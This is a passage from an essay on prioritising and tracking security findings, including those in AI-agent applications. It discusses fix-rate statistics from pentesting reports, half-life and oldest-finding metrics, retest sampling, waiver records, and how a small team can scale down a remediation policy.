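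Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) found about the same share of high-risk findings at the organisations that fix findings fastest and slowest, so the difference in speed seems to arise after the test, though their repairs could differ in difficulty. Cobalt attributes much of the difference to continuous testing, which it sells, and advises companies to prioritise by business impact "rather than ease-of-fix". The comparison doesn't test that advice, because it doesn't show which findings each organisation fixed first.

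Half-life also has a weakness that matters most for effort-first triage. A team can fix the easier half of its serious findings quickly, ignore the harder half and still have an excellent half-life. In the example, doing A's structural fix before B's would cut the half-life of the two serious findings from fifteen weeks to four, but add about 300 points of harm and lost usefulness. Tracking the age of the oldest serious finding exposes this neglect, provided the team counts from discovery and keeps counting when someone merges, renames or downgrades the finding.

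A company with several agents also has to choose whether to calculate its fix rate across all findings or separately for each team. In Cobalt's *The State of Pentesting Report* (2026), organisations fixed only about half of all high-risk findings, but the median organisation fixed 86%. Wade Baker of the Cyentia Institute explains in the report that organisations with many findings tended to fix a smaller share, and they weigh more in the pooled figure. If Cobalt's 38% for AI applications also pools every finding, it should be compared with the pooled figure of about 50%, which makes the gap between AI and other software about 12 percentage points rather than 48.

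Reopened findings show whether closures last. Every quarter, someone outside the team could retest ten closed serious findings, chosen at random. A sample of ten would include at least one failure 89% of the time if one closure in five had failed, but only 40% of the time if one in twenty had, so a single quarter without failures is weak evidence that closures last. The company should also count a finding as reopened when its containment is lifted.

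The useful figures for waivers are how many are in force, how often each has been renewed and who signed them. All of this depends on decent records. According to EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, NIST's companion guidance recommends a database of errors and incidents with dates, severity and responses. The figures should go straight from that database to the executive who accepted the wait, rather than through a verbal summary passed up by several managers, because executives in Cobalt's survey were far more optimistic about deadlines than practitioners.

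### Objections from small teams and from defenders of one rule

A start-up with three engineers can't give every job to a different person, and may reasonably ask whether scoring is worth the time. NIST acknowledges that small and medium-sized organisations may face different challenges. If two people spent fifteen minutes on each of the six findings, scoring would take three person-hours, which is little compared with 42 days of repairs. But scoring ten findings a week that each take half a day to fix would use five person-hours every week. A small team should give minor findings a standard score and discuss only those that might reach the threshold.

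It can also scale down the rest of the policy. One engineer can estimate harm before another estimates effort, and an outside adviser or a founder who doesn't manage the product can sign waivers. Reserving one day a week is better than reserving none, though B would then take thirty weeks. If that is too long and nobody can add time, the company should consider whether it should run an agent that reads strangers' e-mail and has access to customer records.

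The other objection is that a single rule, such as "fix the most severe first", is easier to follow and harder to manipulate. Eight steps give a team more chances to cheat than one, and a tired team will skip some of them. The objection is partly right, because once the team had contained A and B, always doing the most harmful job next led to only about a sixth more harm than the ratio rule. A team that dislikes ratios could therefore drop step 4 with fairly little extra harm, as long as it can finish its list.

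Containment and reserved time are harder to give up, because containment prevents most of the harm and reserved time lets work on large jobs continue when the team is overloaded. A team that wants a policy it can easily remember could use three rules: switch off whatever could do irreversible harm today, spend a fixed day each week on the worst remaining cause, and spend the other days on whatever removes the most harm per hour of work.
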